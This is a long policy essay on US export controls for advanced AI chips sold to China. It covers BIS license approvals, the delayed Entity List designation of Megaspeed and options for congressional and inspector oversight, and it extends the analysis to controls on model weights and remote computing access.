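In November 2026, Congress released an unusual amount of information about chip licenses for China. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips there, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, from December 2025 through May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

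All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. But some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Tencent had been on it since January 2025. The other three appear to have joined in June 2026, although the Pentagon had posted a list with their names in February and quickly withdrawn it. The share that BIS approved for a company already on the list was therefore probably closer to

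150,000 / 879,868 ≈ 17 percent.

Being on this list doesn't bar a company from buying American chips. But the January 2026 rule required exporters to certify that no military user would get access, so BIS should have recorded why it accepted that certification for Tencent. If it did, the explanation isn't public.

The applications also raise questions about how carefully BIS checked buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called "fake companies". The New York Times had found that their offices were empty. Mast said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales to them, but he didn't say that it had.

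Three people told The Information that Under Secretary Kessler has pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. The article describes pressure "in recent months", so the pressure may concern later licenses than the ones the committee released.

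Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that BIS had set strict conditions and limited the volumes. BIS said it consults several agencies on its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought approving about a quarter of the chips requested didn't look like rubber-stamping. That figure is some evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show what share of applications BIS approved, and a company that expects BIS to cut its order can ask for more than it needs.

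Nobody outside the government and the companies knows how many chips reached China. The records list the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved. According to Stanciuc, chips were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back import approvals. Nvidia has since stopped these sales. Beijing may therefore have limited shipments more than BIS did.

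There is no evidence that anyone bought these licenses, but an honest approval and a favor would look much the same in the released data, which don't include BIS's reasons.

### The delay in listing Megaspeed

Officials can also favor a company by leaving it off the Entity List. BIS added no one to the list in the first half of 2026. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how hard such inaction is to check.

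In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing signs of chip diversion. In June 2025, BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. Justice then took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors don't appear to have charged it.

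*Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025. The sources said Commerce Secretary Lutnick resisted because a listing might escalate the trade war with China. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

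The New York Times also reported that Kessler had stopped Commerce's investigation after Nvidia intervened. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report, says Commerce officials denied that senior officials had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. The joint statement describes an ordinary handover to prosecutors. Both accounts fit the known dates, so only the internal messages could settle the matter.

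Ten days after Bessent's remark, the government announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule, which also covers six other companies, cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

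Protecting a trade truce can be a legitimate reason to wait, but the officials who wanted the listing should have been able to get a decision. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit on the End-User Review Committee, and Treasury joins where appropriate. The Trade Representative isn't a member. The committee's published procedures let a majority add a company. State, Defense and Treasury would have had a majority, with three votes out of five. If Treasury had no vote, State and Defense would have had two out of four, one short of a majority. Either the supporters never forced a vote, or they lost one, or Commerce didn't publish the result.

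BIS could record the date of each proposal to list a company and require a vote within 30 days. If the proposal passed, Commerce would have 15 days to publish the listing or send the President and an inspector a signed explanation for the delay. The record should stay secret until the listing is published, because a company that heard about it would stock up on chips. These steps would not make exporters wait longer for licenses.

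### What Congress can already find out

ECRA lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee request license information, but the committee must normally keep it confidential. The full committee can release it after deciding that secrecy would be "contrary to the national interest". The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power on November 19.

The release didn't delay any sale, and it gave the public the buyers' names and the quantities. But it came six months after the last of these approvals, amid a scandal about Nvidia's business in Asia. A majority that wanted to protect the administration could have kept the records secret. This power would be more useful if Congress requested the files every quarter, early enough for BIS to revoke licenses for chips that hadn't shipped.

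The August 2025 reporting law would probably have missed these sales. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that the law requires annual reports on applications to supply companies in arms-embargoed countries that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. None of the four buyers appears to have been on either list, and the law doesn't cover the Pentagon's separate list. Congress could easily fix this by extending the law to companies on the Pentagon's list and to any sale above a certain size.

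H.R. 8289, a House bill that would write the 90-day limit into ECRA, mostly addresses delay. BIS would have to send Congress quarterly reports with average and median processing times by country and type of product, according to Congress Docket, which summarizes legislation. GAO would audit whether BIS had made its decisions quickly enough. These figures would help expose an official who was stalling a company, but not an unjustified approval, because a license that BIS rushed through would improve the median.

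An inspector could also use the same figures to find unusually fast approvals. If licenses for similar sales to China took a median of 210 days and one company's took 40, the inspector would have a reason to open that company's file. The reports should therefore include the fastest approvals as well as the oldest pending cases.

### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

For most countries, the executive branch must formally notify Congress 30 days before completing an arms sale above certain values. Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale.

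Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill, would apply this model to chips. Commerce would have to send Congress the details of a proposed sale of advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern, and Congress would have 30 days to object before BIS could issue the license. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, and *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two that month. In early December, Congress was still weighing which chip controls to put in the final law.

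Congress's power to block an arms sale is limited in practice. Congress could once stop a sale with a resolution that never went to the President. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can overrule an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto. The sale can then go ahead if more than a third of the votes in either house support the veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Both houses then voted against the sales, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

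Congress could get around *Chadha* by banning certain sales unless it passes a law to approve them. That would give Congress a real veto, but a sale could wait months for a vote even if nobody opposed it. Such a rule might suit sales of the newest chips and sales to arms-embargoed countries, since the government expects to approve very few of them.

For the H200, the notice would have been more useful than the veto. Members would have seen Tencent's name before any chips shipped and could have asked Commerce about it privately. Thirty days is a substantial delay, but short compared with the half year Nvidia says its review took. The notice period should run alongside BIS's own review where possible, and apply only to sales of more than 10,000 H200s or the equivalent, the threshold proposed above for public orders.

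### Inspectors and random audits

An inspector general can read the whole file, interview staff and compare one company's treatment with another's. Inspectors found the unrecorded meetings about steel tariffs this way. But inspectors general can't stop a license, and they depend on the President to keep their jobs. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled the firings illegal because Trump hadn't given Congress 30 days' notice, but didn't reinstate the inspectors. GAO is a useful second auditor because it works for Congress.

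If inspectors read only the files that someone complains about, they will miss most favors. They should also choose approvals at random. Suppose that BIS approves 100 chip sales a year and five are favors. An inspector who reads 20 random files has a chance of including at least one of them equal to

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68 percent.

If there are only two favors, the chance falls to 36 percent. The inspector should therefore read the file of every very large sale and use the random sample for the rest. At 15 hours a file, 20 files would take 300 hours a year. The audit would come after approval, so it wouldn't delay sales, but BIS could still stop later shipments if the inspector found a problem.

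An inspector who opens a file must also be able to recognize a favor. The one-page decision form would help because it gives reasons for approvals and records who changed a recommendation. The contact log would help even more. If Kessler did tell staff to hurry the H200 sales, the log would show whether Nvidia had called him first, and whether other companies with similar applications had called and got nothing. The inspector could compare the log with the applicant's own list of contacts to look for calls that an official had left out.

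### Conflicts of interest and the President

A federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a matter in which they, or their spouse, minor child, business partner or employer, have a financial interest. A licensing officer who owns Nvidia shares above a small exempt amount normally has to sell them, get a waiver or leave Nvidia's applications to someone else, and reassigning a case might take a day.

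The law has two large gaps. It doesn't count the financial interests of an official's adult children, although under a separate ethics rule officials should step aside in many such cases unless their agency permits them to take part. It also exempts the President and Vice President, usually on the grounds that nobody can fill in for a president who has to step aside from part of the job. Because of that exemption, section 208 couldn't apply to President Trump's part in the UAE chip agreement, whatever the facts about the Emirati investments in his family's cryptocurrency company.

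Congress could put the duty on the applicant instead. Before BIS issued a license, the exporter and the foreign buyer would have to certify whether they or their governments had paid or invested in any business owned by the President, another senior official or their families. A payment or investment wouldn't automatically block the sale, but BIS would have to send the file to an inspector and the congressional committees at least ten days before issuing the license. This avoids most of the constitutional problem because the President could still decide. If the buyers had answered honestly, this rule would have made the people reviewing the UAE sales look at the $500 million stake before the chips left.

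Foreign governments own many companies through layers of funds, so certifying every payment could be slow. Limiting the question to payments above $100,000 in the past three years would remove most of the work.

### Objections from other departments

Defense, State and Energy are the only departments outside BIS that routinely see an application before BIS approves it. If Kessler overruled them on the H200, they might have appealed to the higher committees, but no public source shows whether they did.

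They could have had good reasons not to appeal. The senior official who signs an appeal serves the same President who announced the sales, and Commerce chairs the committees that decide the appeal. A career analyst who thinks a sale is dangerous can write a memo but has little control over what happens to it.

A better rule would apply automatically whenever BIS approves a chip sale over a written objection. BIS would send the objection to the inspector and the committees, and would hold the license for the five days in which the analyst's department can appeal. The 90-day timetable already includes those five days. Congress would learn of the disagreement even if the department didn't appeal.

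This could lead departments to object to everything to protect themselves from later blame. Congress should see how often each department objects and how many of its objections include specific evidence.

### Lawsuits by outsiders

British campaign groups have gone to court to challenge export licenses that the exporters wanted. The most successful case began in 2016, when the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged the government's decision to keep licensing weapons that the Saudi air force could use in Yemen. The licensing criteria required the government to refuse a license if there was a "clear risk" that the goods might be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law.

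The High Court rejected the claim in 2017, after hearing some of the evidence in secret with special advocates. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for the campaigners. It held that the government had acted irrationally by making no attempt to judge whether earlier Saudi strikes had broken the law, which was plainly relevant to the risk of future violations. It did not rule that the exports were too dangerous.

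The ruling stopped new licenses for about a year but didn't cancel existing ones. In July 2020 the government announced that it had made the missing assessment, found that any violations were isolated incidents, and would resume licensing. The campaigners sued again and lost in 2023. In the first case, the court had required ministers to make the assessment but left them free to reach the same decision.

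A later case shows a limit of court review. In September 2024, Britain suspended about 30 licenses for exports to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza. It made an exception for F-35 fighter parts that go into a shared international supply, arguing that a halt would disrupt the whole program and endanger international security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, challenged the exception. The High Court dismissed the claim in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), considering the exception a political choice for ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters.

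In a similar suit over the H200, a court could decide whether BIS had considered Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list, but not whether Tencent should have the chips. The British campaigners also had published criteria to cite and enough public information about the exports to bring a claim, while the January 2026 rule has no stated test for the final decision.

The United States would have trouble copying this even if Congress ended ECRA's exemption. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury of their own, so Congress can't give every campaign group the right to sue. A competing exporter might qualify, and so might an American cloud company that waited longer for H200s because Nvidia had sent some to China. Congress could let such companies sue over approvals, but they would have commercial motives, and judges should rarely suspend a license while a case is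 pending. The Saudi case took about three years to reach the ruling that mattered, which suggests lawsuits are too slow to be the main check on exports of a product that goes out of date so quickly.

### What each check would have caught

The delays below are what each check would add to a sale.

| Check | What it could have exposed in the H200 approvals | Main weakness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
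| Committee release | Buyers and quantities | It needs a majority and came six months late | None |
| 2025 reporting law | Probably nothing about the four named buyers | It covers the wrong lists | None |
| H.R. 8289 | Unusually fast processing, if the data were detailed enough | It treats speed as success | None |
| 30 days' notice to Congress | Tencent's name before any chips left | A president can veto a resolution | Up to 30 days |
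| Audits by an inspector | Missing or altered reasons | The President can fire inspectors | None |
| Contact logs | Who asked officials to hurry | Officials can omit calls | Minutes |
| Conflict rules | Any official with a stake in the sale | They exempt the President | About a day, or 10 with a reported payment |
| Automatic notice of objections | Approvals over other departments' advice | Departments may object too often | 5 days |
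| Lawsuits by outsiders | A required question that BIS never asked | They take years, and few people can sue | Usually none |

Notice of objections looks like the most useful measure for the effort it takes. It directly addresses the most serious allegation about the H200, and BIS would only have to forward an existing memo. Audits come next because they also cover approvals that no department opposed.

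### Trade secrets and lobbying in Congress

Exporters have a fair complaint about disclosure, because a license file shows who is buying which chips and how many. AMD could use Nvidia's file to approach the same customers, and Chinese chipmakers could see how much demand they might capture.

Inspectors and committee members can read the full file without competitors seeing it, so most of these checks don't require publication. Ninety days after approving a license, BIS could publish the buyer's name, the approximate quantity and a one-sentence reason for the decision, but not prices, technical details or delivery dates. Knowing about an order loses most of its commercial value once the seller has won it. If a company could show that 90 days was too soon, the inspector could allow another 90.

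Moving power to Congress also gives lobbyists more people to lobby. In 2024 a jury convicted Senator Bob Menendez of taking bribes, partly in return for using his position to help Egypt get American weapons and military aid. Menendez had led the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose senior members can informally hold up an arms sale before the official notice. Such a hold has no fixed deadline and needs no public reason, so it gives a member of Congress the same kind of leverage a BIS official has over a pending license.

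A review system for chips should therefore not allow informal holds. The 30 days would run from the date Commerce sent the notice, and only a recorded vote could stop the sale. Members of Congress and their staff would log their contacts with the exporter, its competitors and the buyer's government, as BIS officials would.

Lobbyists could also persuade a committee to keep an embarrassing approval secret, since under present law the committee need only do nothing. Congress could reverse this default by requiring BIS to publish the short summary unless the full committee voted on the record to withhold it for a stated security reason.

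## Applying the design to model weights and remote access

When an inspector finds a chip license that BIS shouldn't have granted, BIS can still stop the shipments that haven't left. It can't do the same with model weights, because a one-terabyte file takes only about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and whoever has it can make more copies for almost nothing.

Weights also lose their value quickly. If a new model stays competitive for six months, a 90-day review takes half of that time, and an appeal may take most of the rest. A wrong approval or a slow one therefore does more damage than it would with chips.

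With remote access, a company in Shanghai can rent processors in Malaysia, or send questions to a model in California, without receiving a chip or a copy of the weights. The provider can cut off access within minutes, but the customer keeps whatever it has already made, including any model it trained on the rented chips.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). The control-list entry, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about what 30,000 H200s can perform in three months at 40 percent of full speed. Exporters needed a license to send these weights abroad, with an exception for companies from the United States and the favored countries. BIS's default was to deny licenses for most other recipients.

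The threshold was clear, but BIS would have had to rely on each developer's own count of its operations. Because the rule excluded published weights, a developer would have needed a license to send weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS had practical and constitutional reasons not to regulate publication, but the exclusion meant that the control covered only weights that developers already wanted to keep secret.

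Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS dropped it two days earlier. In November 2026, BIS deleted the entry, the license requirement, the extension to some foreign-made weights and the definition of "model weights", according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). BIS did not replace them with a new weight control. As of December 2026, a company can therefore send closed weights to most countries without a license, unless the recipient or the end use is banned.

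### The June 2026 order against two models

The government has restricted models without using that entry. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic suspended access to both, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

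Accounts of the reason for the order differ. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Commerce never explained the order, and that it followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both accounts could be true if officials told reporters more than they told the company. A weakness in the safeguards would be a legitimate reason to act quickly, but a wish to punish the company would not.

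On June 26 the government let some US companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials who choose which companies get a powerful model first give those companies a valuable advantage, even if it lasts only four days.

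The order was also hard to reconcile with BIS's position. As *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, BIS had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its US server, provided that they can't download it and don't receive code or controlled technology. Someone in London who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without receiving the model's weights.

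The restrictions lasted 18 days. Under the 14-day appeal proposed for "is informed" letters, an independent panel would have answered Anthropic on June 26.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's November rule controls remote access by controlling the chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or owned by a parent there. In H200s, that is

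12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 759.

The data center's location doesn't matter. Morrison Foerster notes that several data centers count as one if they are networked to share work.

A Chinese company can still do a lot of training below this threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s. H200s compute about as fast, so 759 of them could do the same work in roughly five months. They would need over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of full speed.

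The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold, its operator needs a license, even if the operator wasn't involved in the original export. An operator that was already over the threshold must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS (2026) had told legitimate data centers that they didn't have to stop their operations.

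The operator must obtain the license within that 90-day period, not just apply for it, but BIS's own timetable allows 90 days for a decision. An operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline because BIS was slow, and an official could put a company in breach by not acting on its application. BIS should let anyone who applies by a fixed date continue until BIS decides, while keeping the power to order a stop.

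BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. The exemption saves ordinary businesses from needing a license, but the same chips can also train a language model, so operators that rely on the exemption should have to keep records of what their customers run. According to Gayed, the reports on chips sent to American-owned buyers in the five newly added countries are monthly.

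The rule also gives officials room to bargain. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with penalties that include import restrictions. A government could easily be unsure how to avoid these penalties, and might offer an investment instead.

Commerce issued the rule without advance notice or comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This prevented a rush to ship chips, but companies have to follow the threshold while arguing about it. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the comment period, which ends on January 19, to address how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

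Early reactions to the rule depended on which part people read. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed an end to "dangerous export control loopholes". Gayed, who writes for investors, called the rule one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy because it ended the worldwide quotas. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

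Congress may go further and let BIS regulate the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), would add control over remote access to ECRA. This would give BIS a firmer legal basis, but it would also extend ECRA's exemption from court review to cloud services unless Congress changed the exemption at the same time.

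### Whether weights are speech

Unlike chips, which are products, model weights are information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a license to publish information.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export license. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licensing scheme as applied to such code. The opinion isn't binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

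Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights can argue that publishing them lets researchers examine a model, criticize it and build on it. People can't read weights directly, but the Second Circuit held in 2001 that code may be speech even if only a machine can easily read it. If protection depended on easy reading, the government could require a license to publish a photograph in digital form but not on paper.

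Opponents answer that no one writes weights to express anything. A training program produces them, and most people who download them want to run the model. The *Bernstein* panel itself said that much software is not expressive. The Second Circuit also upheld an order against posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

A court would probably treat publishing weights differently from transferring them privately. A scientist who posts weights with a paper is communicating with other scientists, while a company that sends encrypted weights to a data center, where no one is supposed to look at them, is installing a product. The 2025 control applied only to private transfers, which made it much easier to defend.

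### What the Constitution requires of a speech license

If publishing weights is speech, a licensing system for it would need stricter procedures than BIS uses for chips. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the censors had no short deadline and a refused exhibitor had to start a lawsuit. It required three safeguards:

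1. The censor must either issue the license or go to court, where it has to prove its case.
2. It can block the film before a ruling only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on sidewalks, or add any terms the mayor thought necessary. The Court held that a license for speech needs standards that limit the official's discretion, because otherwise no one can tell a legitimate refusal from censorship. It also held that the newspaper could challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit.

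BIS's process would fail these tests. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the same 90-day timetable that chip exporters face today, because an application could go to the President, who had no deadline. It also objected to the lack of court review and of a firm time limit on internal appeals. A "case-by-case" policy with no stated criteria would be hard to defend under *Lakewood*, and courts could still hear a constitutional challenge despite ECRA's exemption.

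Commerce could reasonably reply that it is regulating what a model can do, not what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system that ignores the content of speech doesn't need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, though it must still have adequate standards and allow access to a court.

Even so, *Freedman* is a good model for any rule on publishing weights, because it prevents the government from blocking speech by failing to respond. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted limits of 14 days for customs officials to start a case over seized pictures and 60 days for a judge to decide it. With the same limits, a developer would notify Commerce before publishing a very capable model and could publish on day 15 unless the government had gone to court. If it had, the release could be delayed by up to 74 days in total.

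An overworked office could miss the 14-day deadline, and the weights would then be online forever. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring notice only for models that show dangerous abilities on a published test, so that officials would have few notices to read.

### Chips, weights and remote access compared

Private transfers and remote access can use the chip procedures with different time limits and defaults.

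| | Advanced AI chips | Closed weights sent privately | Remote access to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | BIS can stop chips that haven't shipped | None once someone has copied the file | The provider can cut off the customer, who keeps what it has made |
| Best default outcome | Escalation, or approval for repeat orders | Escalation | Small existing services continue, and everything else escalates |
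| Deadline | 15, 45 or 90 days | 20 days for a new host, 5 for a new version there | 30 days |
| What BIS can monitor afterward | The number and location of chips, and customer records | Logins, encryption keys and large outgoing transfers, but nothing after a leak | Customers' identities, computing volume and payments |
| Who would appeal a refusal | The chipmaker | The developer or the host | The data center operator |

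Letting a small existing service continue for 30 days carries a small risk. At 40 percent of full speed, 759 H200s would do about 8 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than a hundredth of the 2025 weight threshold. A customer renting 20,000 H200s could reach about a fifth of the threshold, so BIS should have to approve a service of that size before it continues.

Monitoring remote use depends on knowing who the users are, so BIS could require cloud companies to screen remote users in the way Pillsbury describes in its account of the January 2026 chip rule. Cloud companies have a commercial reason to overlook a customer's Chinese parent company, so an outside auditor should check a sample of their customers.

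### A developer that wants to host weights in Japan

Suppose a California developer called Cedar has a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants to put the weights in a Japanese company's data center near Osaka so that hospitals can use the model without sending patient records abroad.

In December 2026, Cedar doesn't need a license if the host isn't on a blacklist and Cedar knows of no banned end use. It probably wouldn't have needed one under the 2025 control either, because Japan was one of the favored countries. But if a Chinese carmaker's Tokyo office used more than 759 H200s' worth of the host's computing, the host could need a license under the chip rule for chips it already owns. Cedar's contract should therefore specify who counts each customer's use.

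Now suppose Congress has brought back weight licensing with the deadlines in the table. Cedar's application describes who owns the host, who can log in to the machines and where Cedar keeps the encryption keys. On day 5, BIS asks about a maintenance contractor with a Chinese parent company. Cedar takes five days to answer, so the deadline moves from day 20 to day 25.

BIS could approve the transfer on four conditions, each tied to the risk of theft:

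- The contractor loses its access before the weights arrive.
- Cedar keeps the keys and can refuse to restart the model.
- An outside team tries to steal a dummy file first.
- The host reports any break-in within 24 hours.

The conditions have to work before the transfer, because cutting off the host later wouldn't recover a stolen copy. The theft test might take a week, but that risk makes the delay worthwhile. If the host passes, Cedar can send it new versions after five days' notice.

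If BIS misses day 25, the case goes to the Deputy Secretary for five days. Cedar can then treat further silence as a refusal and get an answer from the appeals panel within 14 days:

25 + 5 + 14 = 44 days.

That is about a quarter of a six-month commercial life. The proposed chip timetable, with a 45-day review and a 75-day appeal, would take two-thirds of it. The faster version needs reviewers who understand computer security. If BIS received 50 such applications a year and each took 60 hours, it would need two full-time reviewers, plus a third reviewer to cover absences and surges.

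Cedar can also serve some Japanese customers from California while it waits. The delay would mostly affect hospitals that need to keep their records in Japan. BIS should consider this alternative, because it means a few extra days of checking would do less harm to everyone else.

If Congress kept the 2025 exclusion and added no rule on publication, Cedar could still get the weights to Osaka after a refusal by publishing them for anyone to download, including the host. Few developers would give away a valuable model to get around a license, but a developer about to replace its model anyway might.
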